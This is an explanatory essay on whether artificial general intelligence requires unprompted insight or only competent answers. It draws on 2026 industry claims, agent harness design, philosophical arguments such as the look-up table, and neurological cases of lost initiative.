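# Does general intelligence require unprompted insight, or only competent answers?

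## The dispute and the ideas it combines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition, and they disagree, among other things, about whether such a system must do anything unprompted. Most people use AI by typing a question or setting a task, to which the system responds. Some hold that a system that responds well enough, over a wide enough range of tasks, already has general intelligence. Others hold that a human-level mind also has ideas nobody asked it for, and that a machine without such ideas falls short however good its answers are.

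The dispute took on practical importance in September 2026, when senior figures at two of the AI industry's largest companies announced that AGI had arrived or very nearly arrived.

### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

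Brockman's other remarks to reporters were more qualified than the headline. He said AGI had arrived in pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had given it legal weight) and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who relays the exchange in the technology column *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

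Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, was blunter. On 6 September he posted on X, "AGI has arrived." OpenAI had used Nvidia's chips to train Astra. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026) compares the post with an earnings call eleven days earlier, when Huang said that AGI was already here "for many tasks" but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and turned to how much money computing power brings in. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts the post as his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

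Both men have a commercial interest in their claims, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. The larger problem is that their claims are unclear. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and journal on AGI, observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test. So nobody can tell from either statement whether a system that only answers questions would qualify as AGI.

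OpenAI's definitions of AGI don't settle whether general intelligence requires unprompted insight. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives a looser OpenAI definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans. A machine that answers brilliantly but otherwise does nothing might meet the looser definition and fail the charter's because it isn't "autonomous". Even that depends on how the word is read, since a worker can be highly autonomous in carrying out a job without having any say in which job it is.

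### Where the term came from, and how it drifted

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could upset the military balance between great powers. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. This definition is based on usefulness and does not require the system to have ideas unprompted.

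Ben Goertzel, rather than the paper, spread the term, as he recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". According to TIME, Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, had reached the phrase independently of Gubrud. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He was less happy with "general" taken literally, because he thinks generality comes in degrees and every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

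At that stage, the term was used mainly by outsiders. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article from September 2026, Musser recalls the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when funding and confidence were low and anyone who talked about building thinking machines risked looking like a crank. Those who talked about it anyway called their goal "AGI". Business leaders have since adopted the term, and Musser says its meaning has shifted so much that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

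The meaning of "AGI" shifts partly because people conflate two scales that Musser separates. One is generality, the range of things a system can do, and the other is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a very narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for something high on both scales, which the field's pioneers would have called superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that others use it to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

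Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with language models, and he and Peter Norvig, of Stanford University, said so in a 2023 essay. He argues that predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters the task also picks up a much wider capacity. After that, he told Musser, there is no fixed limit to the kinds of task people can give the model. Others in the same article are unconvinced. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Goertzel, who has been working with Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark.

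Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher, counts what people can ask of the machine, while Goertzel looks for what it contributes that he would not have thought of. The way present-day systems work when somebody uses them helps explain why this difference matters so much.

### How a language model runs

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A big model has many billions of them. A program sets the weights during training by running the function on an enormous amount of text, checking how well it predicts each next piece, and adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Developers then train the model further, for instance on tasks with answers that a computer can check.

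Using the finished model is a separate process. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them through the function, which produces a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these rounds. When the model produces a token that marks the end of its answer, the software stops, and no process keeps running in which the model could think further about the question.

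The prompt is the input that starts this process. In the familiar case, a person writes it, but it can also come from a program, a clock, or the model's own earlier output.

A model's weights normally stay fixed between training runs, so it does not learn from a conversation the way a person would. A chatbot can seem to remember an earlier remark because the software resends the conversation with each new message. Longer memory usually works in a similar way, with the software saving notes in a file and later adding the relevant ones to the prompt. A model therefore can't build on a good idea from an earlier conversation unless a person or program has saved it where the model will receive it again.

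All the software around the model, which supplies its inputs, memory and tools and decides when it runs, is the harness. A plain chat window is a very simple one. A more elaborate harness can turn the same model into an agent, by running it in a loop:

- The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code.
- The model writes out a request to use one of the tools.
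- The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again.
- This repeats until the model reports that it has finished, or until it hits some limit on time or money.

One instruction from a person can therefore lead to thousands of runs, nearly all of them on prompts that no person wrote. In a demonstration that Fried describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it looked for food and booked a tennis court. A harness can also start the loop without anyone at the keyboard, for example every morning at six or whenever an email comes in.

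One of Astra's test results shows how much the harness matters. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the goal in unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions. According to the AGI Society's report, Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard harness, and the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A claim that "AI" can or can't do something unasked is therefore about a model and a harness together, and changing either may change the answer.

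### The two claims

One side holds that competent answers across most cognitive tasks are enough for general intelligence, even if the system never starts anything itself. This can be called the sufficiency claim. Agüera y Arcas comes close to it, and a comment in the journal *Nature* in February 2026 defended a version at length.

The opposing view, the insight requirement, is that a system lacks human-level general intelligence unless it produces original insights nobody asked for. An insight here is a new understanding of a problem that was not reached by routine steps; in people it often arrives suddenly. The requirement doesn't specify how many fields the insights must come from, so a system with unrequested insights in chemistry alone could meet it. The strong form requires such insights in every field, so a system that had them in chemistry, law and music but never in economics would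 fall short.

According to the sufficiency claim, competent answers across most tasks are enough for general intelligence. According to the insight requirement, general intelligence is impossible without unrequested insights. Together the claims imply that every system with that competence also has such insights, so they conflict only if a system can have the competence without the insights. The clearest such case is an oracle, a system that answers queries accurately and otherwise does nothing. A broad enough oracle is an AGI under the sufficiency claim but not under the insight requirement, however much its answers improve.

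The two sides may be arguing about different things, since the sufficiency claim is about *general* intelligence and the insight requirement is about *human-level* general intelligence. Someone who keeps Musser's two scales apart could accept both claims by saying that an oracle is fully general but below the human level in one respect. Most people who argue over "AGI" don't keep the scales apart, and for them the conflict is real. Someone could also reject both claims. Bach objects to how much a system must read before it can reason well, and neither competent answers nor spontaneous ideas would resolve that objection.

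### Four demands in one phrase

The phrase "original insights nobody asked for, in every field" combines four separate requirements, and a system can meet any one of them while failing the other three.

**Initiation** is starting a train of thought or an action without a request from someone else. An alarm clock does this when it rings while everyone is asleep, though it poses no question and produces nothing new. But its owner set it the night before, and one might count that as the request. The same doubt applies to any model that a harness starts on a timer.

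**Choice of question**, or problem finding, means noticing or formulating a question worth answering, rather than answering one that someone else supplied. Suppose an astronomer starts a program that uses a textbook rule to pick the object in last night's telescope images that most deserves a closer look. The program has chosen what to investigate. But the astronomer started it, the rule is old, and the program is useless outside astronomy.

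**Originality** is newness, either to the mind that has the idea or to everyone. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised the result when the society wrote on 10 September. If the proof holds, it is new to everyone. However, the model did not come up with the question, which had long been one of the most famous in mathematics, and one proof in one branch of mathematics is not evidence of breadth. Newness alone also does not make an insight, since a program that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers by routine steps may well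 print a result no one has seen.

**Breadth** is the range of fields a system covers. An oracle that gave the standard textbook answer in every university subject would have a lot of breadth, but it would only answer questions put to it and would never tell a specialist anything new.

Some of the verdicts on Astra are narrower than they first sound once these demands are separated. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is about originality, and a system could have that spark and still wait to be asked. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a newsletter on education, does not call Astra AGI, partly because it has not shown "open-ended invention". Such invention involves choosing the question as well as originality, because in open-ended work nobody supplies the problem. Bauschard also requires human-level intelligence across the full range of real life, which is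 a demand for breadth. The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's charter concerns initiation at most. An autonomous system that did most paid work better than people do could satisfy the charter without a single original idea, provided the work didn't require one.

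## What "unprompted" can mean

When people call a thought "unprompted", they usually mean initiation, one of the four demands. But the word has several senses, and an AI system can be unprompted in one sense and fully prompted in another.

| Sense | A train of thought is unprompted if... | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| No input | nothing at all came into the system beforehand | A machine with no senses, data or memory has an idea |
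| No request | no person asked for it | An incoming email sets an agent to work |
| Clock | a timer started it | A program runs a model every morning at six |
| Own output | the system's earlier output started it | One thought leads to the next with no message in between |
| Own goal | it serves a goal the system set itself | An agent takes up a project that nobody suggested |

"No input" is the strictest sense. The other four are roughly ordered by how much of the cause has to lie inside the system, from least to most. The clock is technically a special case of "no request", but many products depend on it.

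No existing AI system is unprompted in the sense of receiving no input. A language model needs some text to continue from, so the software has to supply at least a start marker. In *Does AI Get Bored?*, the blogger Kellogg gave models ten hours and nothing to do, but each turn still began with a message counting down the time left.

The no-request sense is easy to meet. A motion-sensitive light switch meets it whenever somebody walks past. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) discuss a robot vacuum cleaner that periodically starts up to check the floor for dust, which they are willing to call a low-level agent. The vacuum also meets the clock sense, but nobody thinks it is close to general intelligence.

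### Assistants that start on a schedule

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the software went through a user's past chats, saved memories and feedback each night, did some research, and delivered the results the next day as a set of cards. Isaac Seiler, a student, had been discussing how to arrange time off during a grant period in Taiwan. He received a card about planning breaks around the dates when train tickets go on sale, and said he would never have looked for that information.

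A scheduled run produced that card without anyone asking for it, but its subject came from a conversation Seiler had started the day before. Users could also tell Pulse what to cover, and many of the students who tested it found it useful only after doing so.

OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, when it opened a new page for scheduled tasks (Engadget, *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, 2026). The company explained the decision in *ChatGPT Pulse* by saying that proactive features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user steer. It advised people who missed their morning cards to ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their past chats and emails. The resulting digest might contain the same ideas, but it would now be a response to a standing request.

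OpenAI has kept extending this kind of work. In July it introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs, whose tasks users can run on a schedule, on a trigger, or to watch for changes. In September it added "dots", which Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time. Fidji Simo of OpenAI had earlier described the ambition behind such products in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. She wanted assistants to understand people's goals and help achieve them without waiting for a prompt. Those goals are still the user's, so an assistant could fit this description completely without being unprompted in the own-goal sense.

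OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a "heartbeat". According to the July 2026 version of its *Heartbeat* documentation, a timer runs the model every 30 minutes by default and sends it a fixed message in place of a user's. The message instructs the model to read a checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. If the checklist is blank, the software skips the run to save money. If there is no checklist, the run goes ahead and the model chooses what to do.

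Bau Lab's guide *OpenClaw AI Agents* says that, besides the timer's message, the model receives background files that the software inserts into the prompt before each run, so the agent doesn't choose to read them. Version 2.0, released in September 2026, changed memory and automations, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) followed in October. Another agent, Hermes, has a similar timer feature that leaves even less to the software, because the user types in both the interval and the prompt, as described in Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

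An always-on agent "is not actually 'always on'", according to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to build one. It spends most of its time asleep. When an event arrives, such as a message, a scheduled task or a signal from another program, the agent does its work, saves a record of what happened, and goes back to sleep.

Headlong, a harness that the Laude Institute released with MIT in August 2026, is higher on the ladder. Its agent has no sleeping periods. Each run ends by scheduling the next, and the record of earlier thoughts goes into the new prompt, so the agent continues even if nobody writes to it. Messages from people arrive as extra observations in the same stream. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) reports that the institute's own agent, Audel, comes up with its own projects and sometimes contacts people about its progress. Audel has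 also sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight neglected branches of that colleague's code (a branch is a separate working copy), followed ten minutes later by a correction to its count.

That puts Headlong on the own-output rung, and arguably on the own-goal rung too. But it runs on an endless loop that calls a language model with an instruction such as "choose the next thought given your past thoughts".

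### Whether a timer removes the prompt

A timer that sends a model the words "think of something" is still prompting it. OpenClaw's chat history leaves out the timer's messages, so a user who has switched on delivery sees only the alerts, which can look unprompted.

A more useful test is how much of the resulting thought the prompt accounts for. Suppose the checklist includes looking for urgent emails, and the agent reports one at half past two. The person who wrote the checklist chose the topic and the standard of success, and the timer only delayed the answer.

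Headlong's instruction explains much less. The same few words precede every thought, so they can't explain why Audel audited somebody's code on one occasion and did something else on another. The explanation must be in the rest of the input (the colleagues' messages, the files, the record of earlier thoughts) and in the model's training. But the instruction does explain why the agent thinks at all, since deleting it would stop the agent.

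The loop delivers an instruction in plain English to a model trained to follow instructions. One could fairly object that the loop itself is more like a pulse than a request, since a person whose heart stops also stops thinking, but that comparison doesn't cover the instruction.

A timer that sends "think of something" therefore makes a general request for ideas without asking for any particular one. Whether that disqualifies the result depends on how one reads "insights nobody asked for". It seems reasonable to require only that nobody asked for that particular insight or named its topic. If a general request were enough to disqualify an insight, a scientist on a research salary would never have had an unprompted one, because the employer is paying for ideas. A system like Headlong could meet the narrower condition, though an assistant working through a checklist mostly couldn't.

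### The regress argument

Defenders of AI systems sometimes reply that people are always responding to something too. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose an idea is unprompted only if nothing outside the thinker set it off.
2. Human ideas follow from earlier events, such as a smell, an empty stomach or a remark remembered from last week.
3. If the earlier event was outside the person, the idea was prompted. If it was inside, that event had a cause as well.
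4. Memories come from past experience, and needs come from the body and its evolutionary history. Traced back far enough, the causes always lead outside the thinker.
5. So no human idea is unprompted in this sense, and a test that required unprompted ideas would fail every human being.

A requirement for *human-level* intelligence can't exclude all humans, so anyone who holds the insight requirement has to choose a weaker sense of "unprompted".

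The fourth premise is the most open to attack, since some events in the brain may be partly random and have no complete outside cause. But randomness doesn't help much, because an idea that began with a random event in a nerve cell is no more the thinker's own doing than one that began with a smell. If randomness were enough, a programmer could supply it to any chatbot with a random number generator.

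The argument shows that having causes doesn't separate machines from people. It doesn't show that all causes are alike, though it is sometimes used that way. An office may employ one person who does only what the manager asks and another who brings proposals. Both people's behavior has causes, but the manager can still tell them apart. The first person works on topics the manager chooses, while the second finds topics through memory, observation and things they care about.

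Humans also have internal processes that keep prompting them to think and act. Hunger returns whether or not anyone mentions food, and an unresolved worry can interrupt an unrelated task. A chatbot has no such process running between messages. An agent like Audel has a substitute, but an external instruction drives it.

"Unprompted" can also mean that an agent sets its own goals. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents work out the plans and intermediate steps. For example, a passenger chooses the destination and the driverless car finds the route. Humans also revise their goals. Chai and Railton treat this difference as a matter of degree, because the general idea of an agent doesn't require its goals to come from outside.

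### Ideas the thinker did not intend

Philosophers of creativity often use "spontaneous" in another sense, unrelated to requests. Maria Kronfeldner, who has written on whether creativity can have an ordinary causal explanation, calls an idea spontaneous when it arises outside the thinker's intentional control, though it can have any number of causes. A really new idea is hard to reach any other way, because intending exactly that idea in advance would mean already having it.

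Thought can be self-started or unintended without being both. A chemist whose employer wants a stronger glue may struggle for months and then see the answer while washing up. The employer asked for the solution, but the chemist had no control over its arrival. A retired clerk may decide, without being asked, to check every date in the family tree, and then work through them in order, intending each step.

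So a chatbot's waiting for a question is no evidence that its answers lack spontaneity in Kronfeldner's sense. It is harder to say what would count as evidence of spontaneity. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so neither the user nor the developer intends the exact words, but nobody intends the result of a dice roll either. A system's thoughts can go beyond its intentions only if it has intentions. The best candidates for spontaneity are agents that write out a plan and then produce something useful that wasn't part of it.

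### People who think when someone asks

Some people with brain damage lose most of their initiative but keep much of their ability to respond. Neurologists call the condition auto-activation deficit, or loss of psychic self-activation. It follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These groups of nerve cells deep in the brain work with the frontal cortex to select and start actions. The neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues in Paris described early cases in the 1980s, including one after a wasp sting and another after carbon monoxide poisoning.

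In daily life the effects can be extreme. One morning, the parents of a 19-year-old woman who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning left her on a bench in a Corsican village for a short rest. They found her still there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburned on a beach because she stayed where she was as the shade of her umbrella moved away.

The case most relevant to intelligence is that of a 60-year-old university professor who had been so energetic that he started work at three in the morning. Small strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, on both sides. In more than seven years of follow-up, he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat silent and motionless until the first question, then answered appropriately, if briefly. Whenever the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about while he waited, he said he had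 been thinking of nothing. He could still do some of his teaching by routine, and he attended board meetings but never spoke unprompted.

Testing found that the professor had a high level of intellectual functioning, normal concentration and intact memory. His one marked failure was on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the examiner has a secret rule for sorting cards and the patient has to work it out from hearing "right" or "wrong". After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule. The test came with instructions, like any other, but he had to come up with his own guesses, so being asked to do something was not always enough for him to do it well.

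Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, published a more detailed set of scores for LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. When he came out of a 15-day coma he neither spoke nor started any activity unless someone stimulated him, and on direct questioning he reported complete mental emptiness. The researchers tested him 4, 15 and 36 months after the cardiac arrest, though his lack of initiative prevented them from completing the first round. These are some of the later results:

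| Test | Normal average | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with visual patterns (Raven's matrices) | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Words produced in a given category | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Words recalled without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Words recalled in total, once cues were added | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Correct card sorts found unaided | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Card sorts made from explicit cues | 23 | 24 | 24 |

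At 15 months, LD's pattern reasoning was average. He did badly when he had to produce the material himself, and far better with cues. One deficit, an inability to start acting or remembering without outside help, seems to explain all of this.

The later results count against that reading. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly, and reported more mental activity, but his recall without cues did not improve. Starting something unasked and finding an answer without a hint therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, and an AI system might likewise have one ability without the other.

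Riveros and colleagues also cite one earlier patient who had the behavioural disorder without trouble in planning and mental flexibility, and another who had that trouble without any loss of self-activation. Such clear separations are rare. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a stroke patient who had planning problems and false memories as well as a loss of initiative. LD was not a clear case either. His injury was diffuse, and he scored 22 and then 20 on a standard screening test for dementia, where the normal average is 28.

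Researchers have more than one account of what the damage takes away. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* proposes that the basal ganglia stop amplifying the relevant signal, so the frontal cortex has trouble picking it out and starting an action. Another team studied a patient who had become insensitive to rewards and whose motivation improved with a drug that acts like the brain chemical dopamine. LD had taken levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, with no visible effect. On either account, the fault lies largely in the process that starts thinking.

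A patient who reports an empty mind may have had a thought and forgotten it, or felt no urge to mention it. Healthy people also sometimes say their minds were blank, and Andrillon and Demertzi (2025), in *Where is my mind*, note that researchers have defined such episodes in widely varying ways.

*Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit with healthy people. Some patients reported dreams when woken from REM sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreaming, including patients whose minds were blank by day. The researchers suggested that dreaming starts from the brainstem, below the regions responsible for higher thought (Popular Science's *Where Do Dreams Come From?*). Nobody requests a dream and the dreamer doesn't usually intend it, so these patients apparently still had involuntary thoughts,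 even though they had lost the ability to start thinking when awake.

### What the patients show about intelligence

The professor is about as close as a human comes to an oracle, a system that only answers. If he kept his general intelligence after the strokes, then general intelligence does not require initiation, and we can't rule out an oracle as an AGI just because it only answers. His doctors treated his condition as a disorder of motivation and behaviour, and most people would probably still consider someone who reasons and remembers as he did intelligent.

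However, every test he took began with somebody asking him to do something, so the tests couldn't detect the loss of an ability that shows only when nobody is asking. Anyone who infers from his scores that his intelligence was intact is assuming that intelligence consists in what one can do on request, which is the sufficiency claim. A supporter of the insight requirement can accept all the scores and still maintain that a scholar who no longer has a question of his own has lost part of a human-level mind. The cases can't settle which description is right, but they do show that a supporter of the insight requirement has to say the strokes left the professor below human-level general intelligence, despite his performance when asked.

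Another reply is that the patients developed their abilities while they still had initiative. The professor had been curious for decades, and LD had grown up exploring, choosing and asking questions. Their cases show that people can keep their abilities after losing initiative, but not that anyone could acquire those abilities without it.

Chai and Railton give a reason to take this seriously when they argue that agents learn by acting, because an action is also an experiment whose outcome can contradict what the agent expected. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. But they also gave it the game and the aim of winning, so although it needed to act and get feedback, it never had to choose what to learn. If the same holds for broader abilities, a system could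 acquire them through activity that other people started, and the patients' history would matter less than it first appears.

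## The argument that answering is enough

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two of them philosophers, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They granted that the models don't act unprompted, and answered that intelligence doesn't require it. Other philosophers soon replied, many of them in the comments under two blog posts, Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*

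### The argument in six steps

Chen and colleagues wrote an essay, not a proof, and much of it deals with objections unrelated to initiative, such as the models' factual errors. The part about initiative comes to this:

1. A system has general intelligence if its cognitive abilities have enough breadth and depth, and clear cases such as human beings show how much is enough.
2. We judge other people's abilities by their behaviour, and we should judge machines the same way.
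3. Judged that way, current language models have enough breadth and depth.
4. An oracle that gave accurate answers when queried, and never started anything, would be intelligent.
5. So a system can be intelligent without forming its own goals or acting unprompted.
6. So the fact that language models don't do those things is no reason to deny them general intelligence.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the authors' explanation of the two terms in the first step. Breadth means ability in several domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, and depth means strong performance in them. The authors give no stricter definition, and they think any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Instead, they reason from examples, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which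 don't. Much therefore depends on whether the oracle is a good example.

The claim that models have enough breadth and depth rests on test results. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the person from the machine. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans, Erika Johnson reports in the University of California's account of the essay. The essay also cites gold-medal results in olympiads and notes that no single person masters every subject either. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires unprompted insight can accept all of this, because the models achieved those results only in response to requests.

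### Which tasks count

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed a shift in how the authors use "general intelligence". They begin with a familiar definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, the authors call that requirement anthropocentric. But their definition was already anthropocentric, since it measures machines against humans. By that definition, Story argued, a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still not have AGI, because it would lack human abilities such as motor control.

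The authors' best defence is the word "almost" in their definition, which allows for some gaps. They can argue that motor control is one of these by citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech for much of his career. Johnson gives another of their examples, the octopus, which can control eight arms independently. Humans can't, and nobody thinks them less generally intelligent for it. That example doesn't answer Story, who was asking about abilities humans have, because it shows that general intelligence needn't include abilities they lack.

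"Almost all" could excuse anything machines are bad at unless there is some rule about which gaps are harmless. One possible rule is that a gap is harmless if a person could have it and still count as generally intelligent. Poor motor control is clearly harmless by this rule. Lack of initiative is harmless only if people with auto-activation deficit, who may reason well when asked but seldom start anything, count as generally intelligent, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

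The word "task" causes another problem, which Story didn't raise. A task is normally something people set for each other or for themselves. If researchers give a machine a list of tasks one by one, they will never find out what it does when it has no task, however long the list is. Defining general intelligence by tasks therefore favours the sufficiency claim before anyone has argued for it. The authors could widen "cognitive task" to include noticing a problem nobody has mentioned, but then they would have to argue that this task is one of the few that a general intelligence need not be able to do.

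### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin objects to the second step, which concerns behaviour. He revived a thought experiment best known from a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block. If a typed conversation has a fixed maximum length, it can go only a finite number of ways, so programmers could in principle write a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation. Their machine would look up the conversation so far and print the stored reply. It would pass any typed test of intelligence, yet Maudlin says that nobody would credit the machine with intelligence, only its programmers.

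No one could build this machine, because a keyboard of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters, and the visible universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant because the example is meant to make a conceptual point. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, the behaviour isn't the same thing as intelligence.

He concludes that behaviour is evidence of intelligence only when combined with everything else we know about where it came from. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should stop trusting that glance after learning that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, an answer can be good evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person, because we know a human brain produced it, but the same words can be poor evidence when they come from a language model, because we know engineers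 built it.

A defender of the Nature argument can accept that principle and apply it to language models, because we know they don't work like the table. A model has far fewer weights than there are possible questions, so it can't store a separate answer to each. Models have also solved olympiad problems that were new when they received them. Some process must be working out the answers. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system with mostly good output can be much smaller than the universe. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

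The look-up table would be no more intelligent if it could speak without being prompted. Its programmers could add a clock and some extra rows, for instance for when nobody has typed for an hour. The machine would then open conversations, change the subject and announce discoveries that the programmers had written in. So the table is as much of a problem for anyone who measures intelligence by counting unprompted insights as it is for Chen and colleagues.

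The oracle example needs one change. It describes the oracle only by its answers, which a gigantic table could also give. The argument needs an oracle that works out its answers.

In a related objection, Salvaggio argues that it is circular to test language models for the outward signs of thought, because engineers build them to produce those signs. This is a fair criticism of tests that a machine passes by seeming human, but it is weaker where someone can check the result. Salvaggio concedes this about computer code, where a user can see whether it runs.

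### Is the oracle generally intelligent?

The authors compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, by which they mean only a system that answers questions correctly and is otherwise idle. The Greeks believed that a god spoke through the real oracle, and an anonymous commenter on Leiter Reports objected that such an oracle has purposes and merely chooses to wait. The authors' definition excludes such purposes, but readers who find it natural to call the oracle intelligent may be thinking of the god who was said to speak through it.

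The essay's other examples are an alien that communicates by radio, a brain kept alive in a vat, and Hawking. The essay uses them to show that intelligence doesn't need a working body. They work well for that, but they don't support the claim about initiative. The alien may well have decided to send the signal, the brain could wonder about anything it liked, and Hawking chose his own research problems. The essay also mentions an entity that answers any question accurately but never moves. Even that entity might have plenty of thoughts of its own between questions.

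The claim then rests on the oracle alone, and Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the oracle can't support it. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, a system that never forms goals isn't generally intelligent, however accurate it is. Saying that the oracle would be intelligent anyway denies Conner's view without giving a reason. He also suspects that the paper switches between "intelligent" and "generally intelligent". Most people would probably call an accurate oracle intelligent, but the conclusion requires it to be generally intelligent.

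Chen and colleagues might reply that philosophers often test a definition against examples, and that if people with no stake in the matter readily call the oracle generally intelligent, their judgement is some evidence that it is. That evidence is weaker because no one has asked them about *general* intelligence in particular.

A better reply is that "forming new goals" can mean either working out which goals suit a situation or adopting goals unasked. Suppose a company sends an engineer to a factory that keeps producing cracked tiles, with the instruction "sort it out". The engineer has to work out what to aim for, perhaps drying the clay more slowly or replacing a supplier. This clearly takes intelligence, but the engineer was asked to do it. An oracle could do the same work if someone described the factory and asked what to aim for, though it couldn't take up the problem unasked. Conner's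 argument makes a good case that general intelligence includes working out suitable goals, but it gives much less reason to think that a system must also adopt them unasked.

The Leiter Reports commenter who raised the point about Delphi tries to close that gap. The commenter argues that a general intelligence has to cope with open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the goal, so it must have agency, the capacity to generate goals and decide which are worth pursuing. The tile factory is a counterexample to the claim that nobody specifies the goal in an open-ended situation, because its problem was open-ended and there was still a request. A situation can be completely new to someone even when another person has asked them to deal with it.

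The same commenter says that a tool's intelligence is derivative when its goals come from the user. That seems too strong. A student who solves an exam problem didn't choose the problem and may not care about it, but the solution is still the student's own work.

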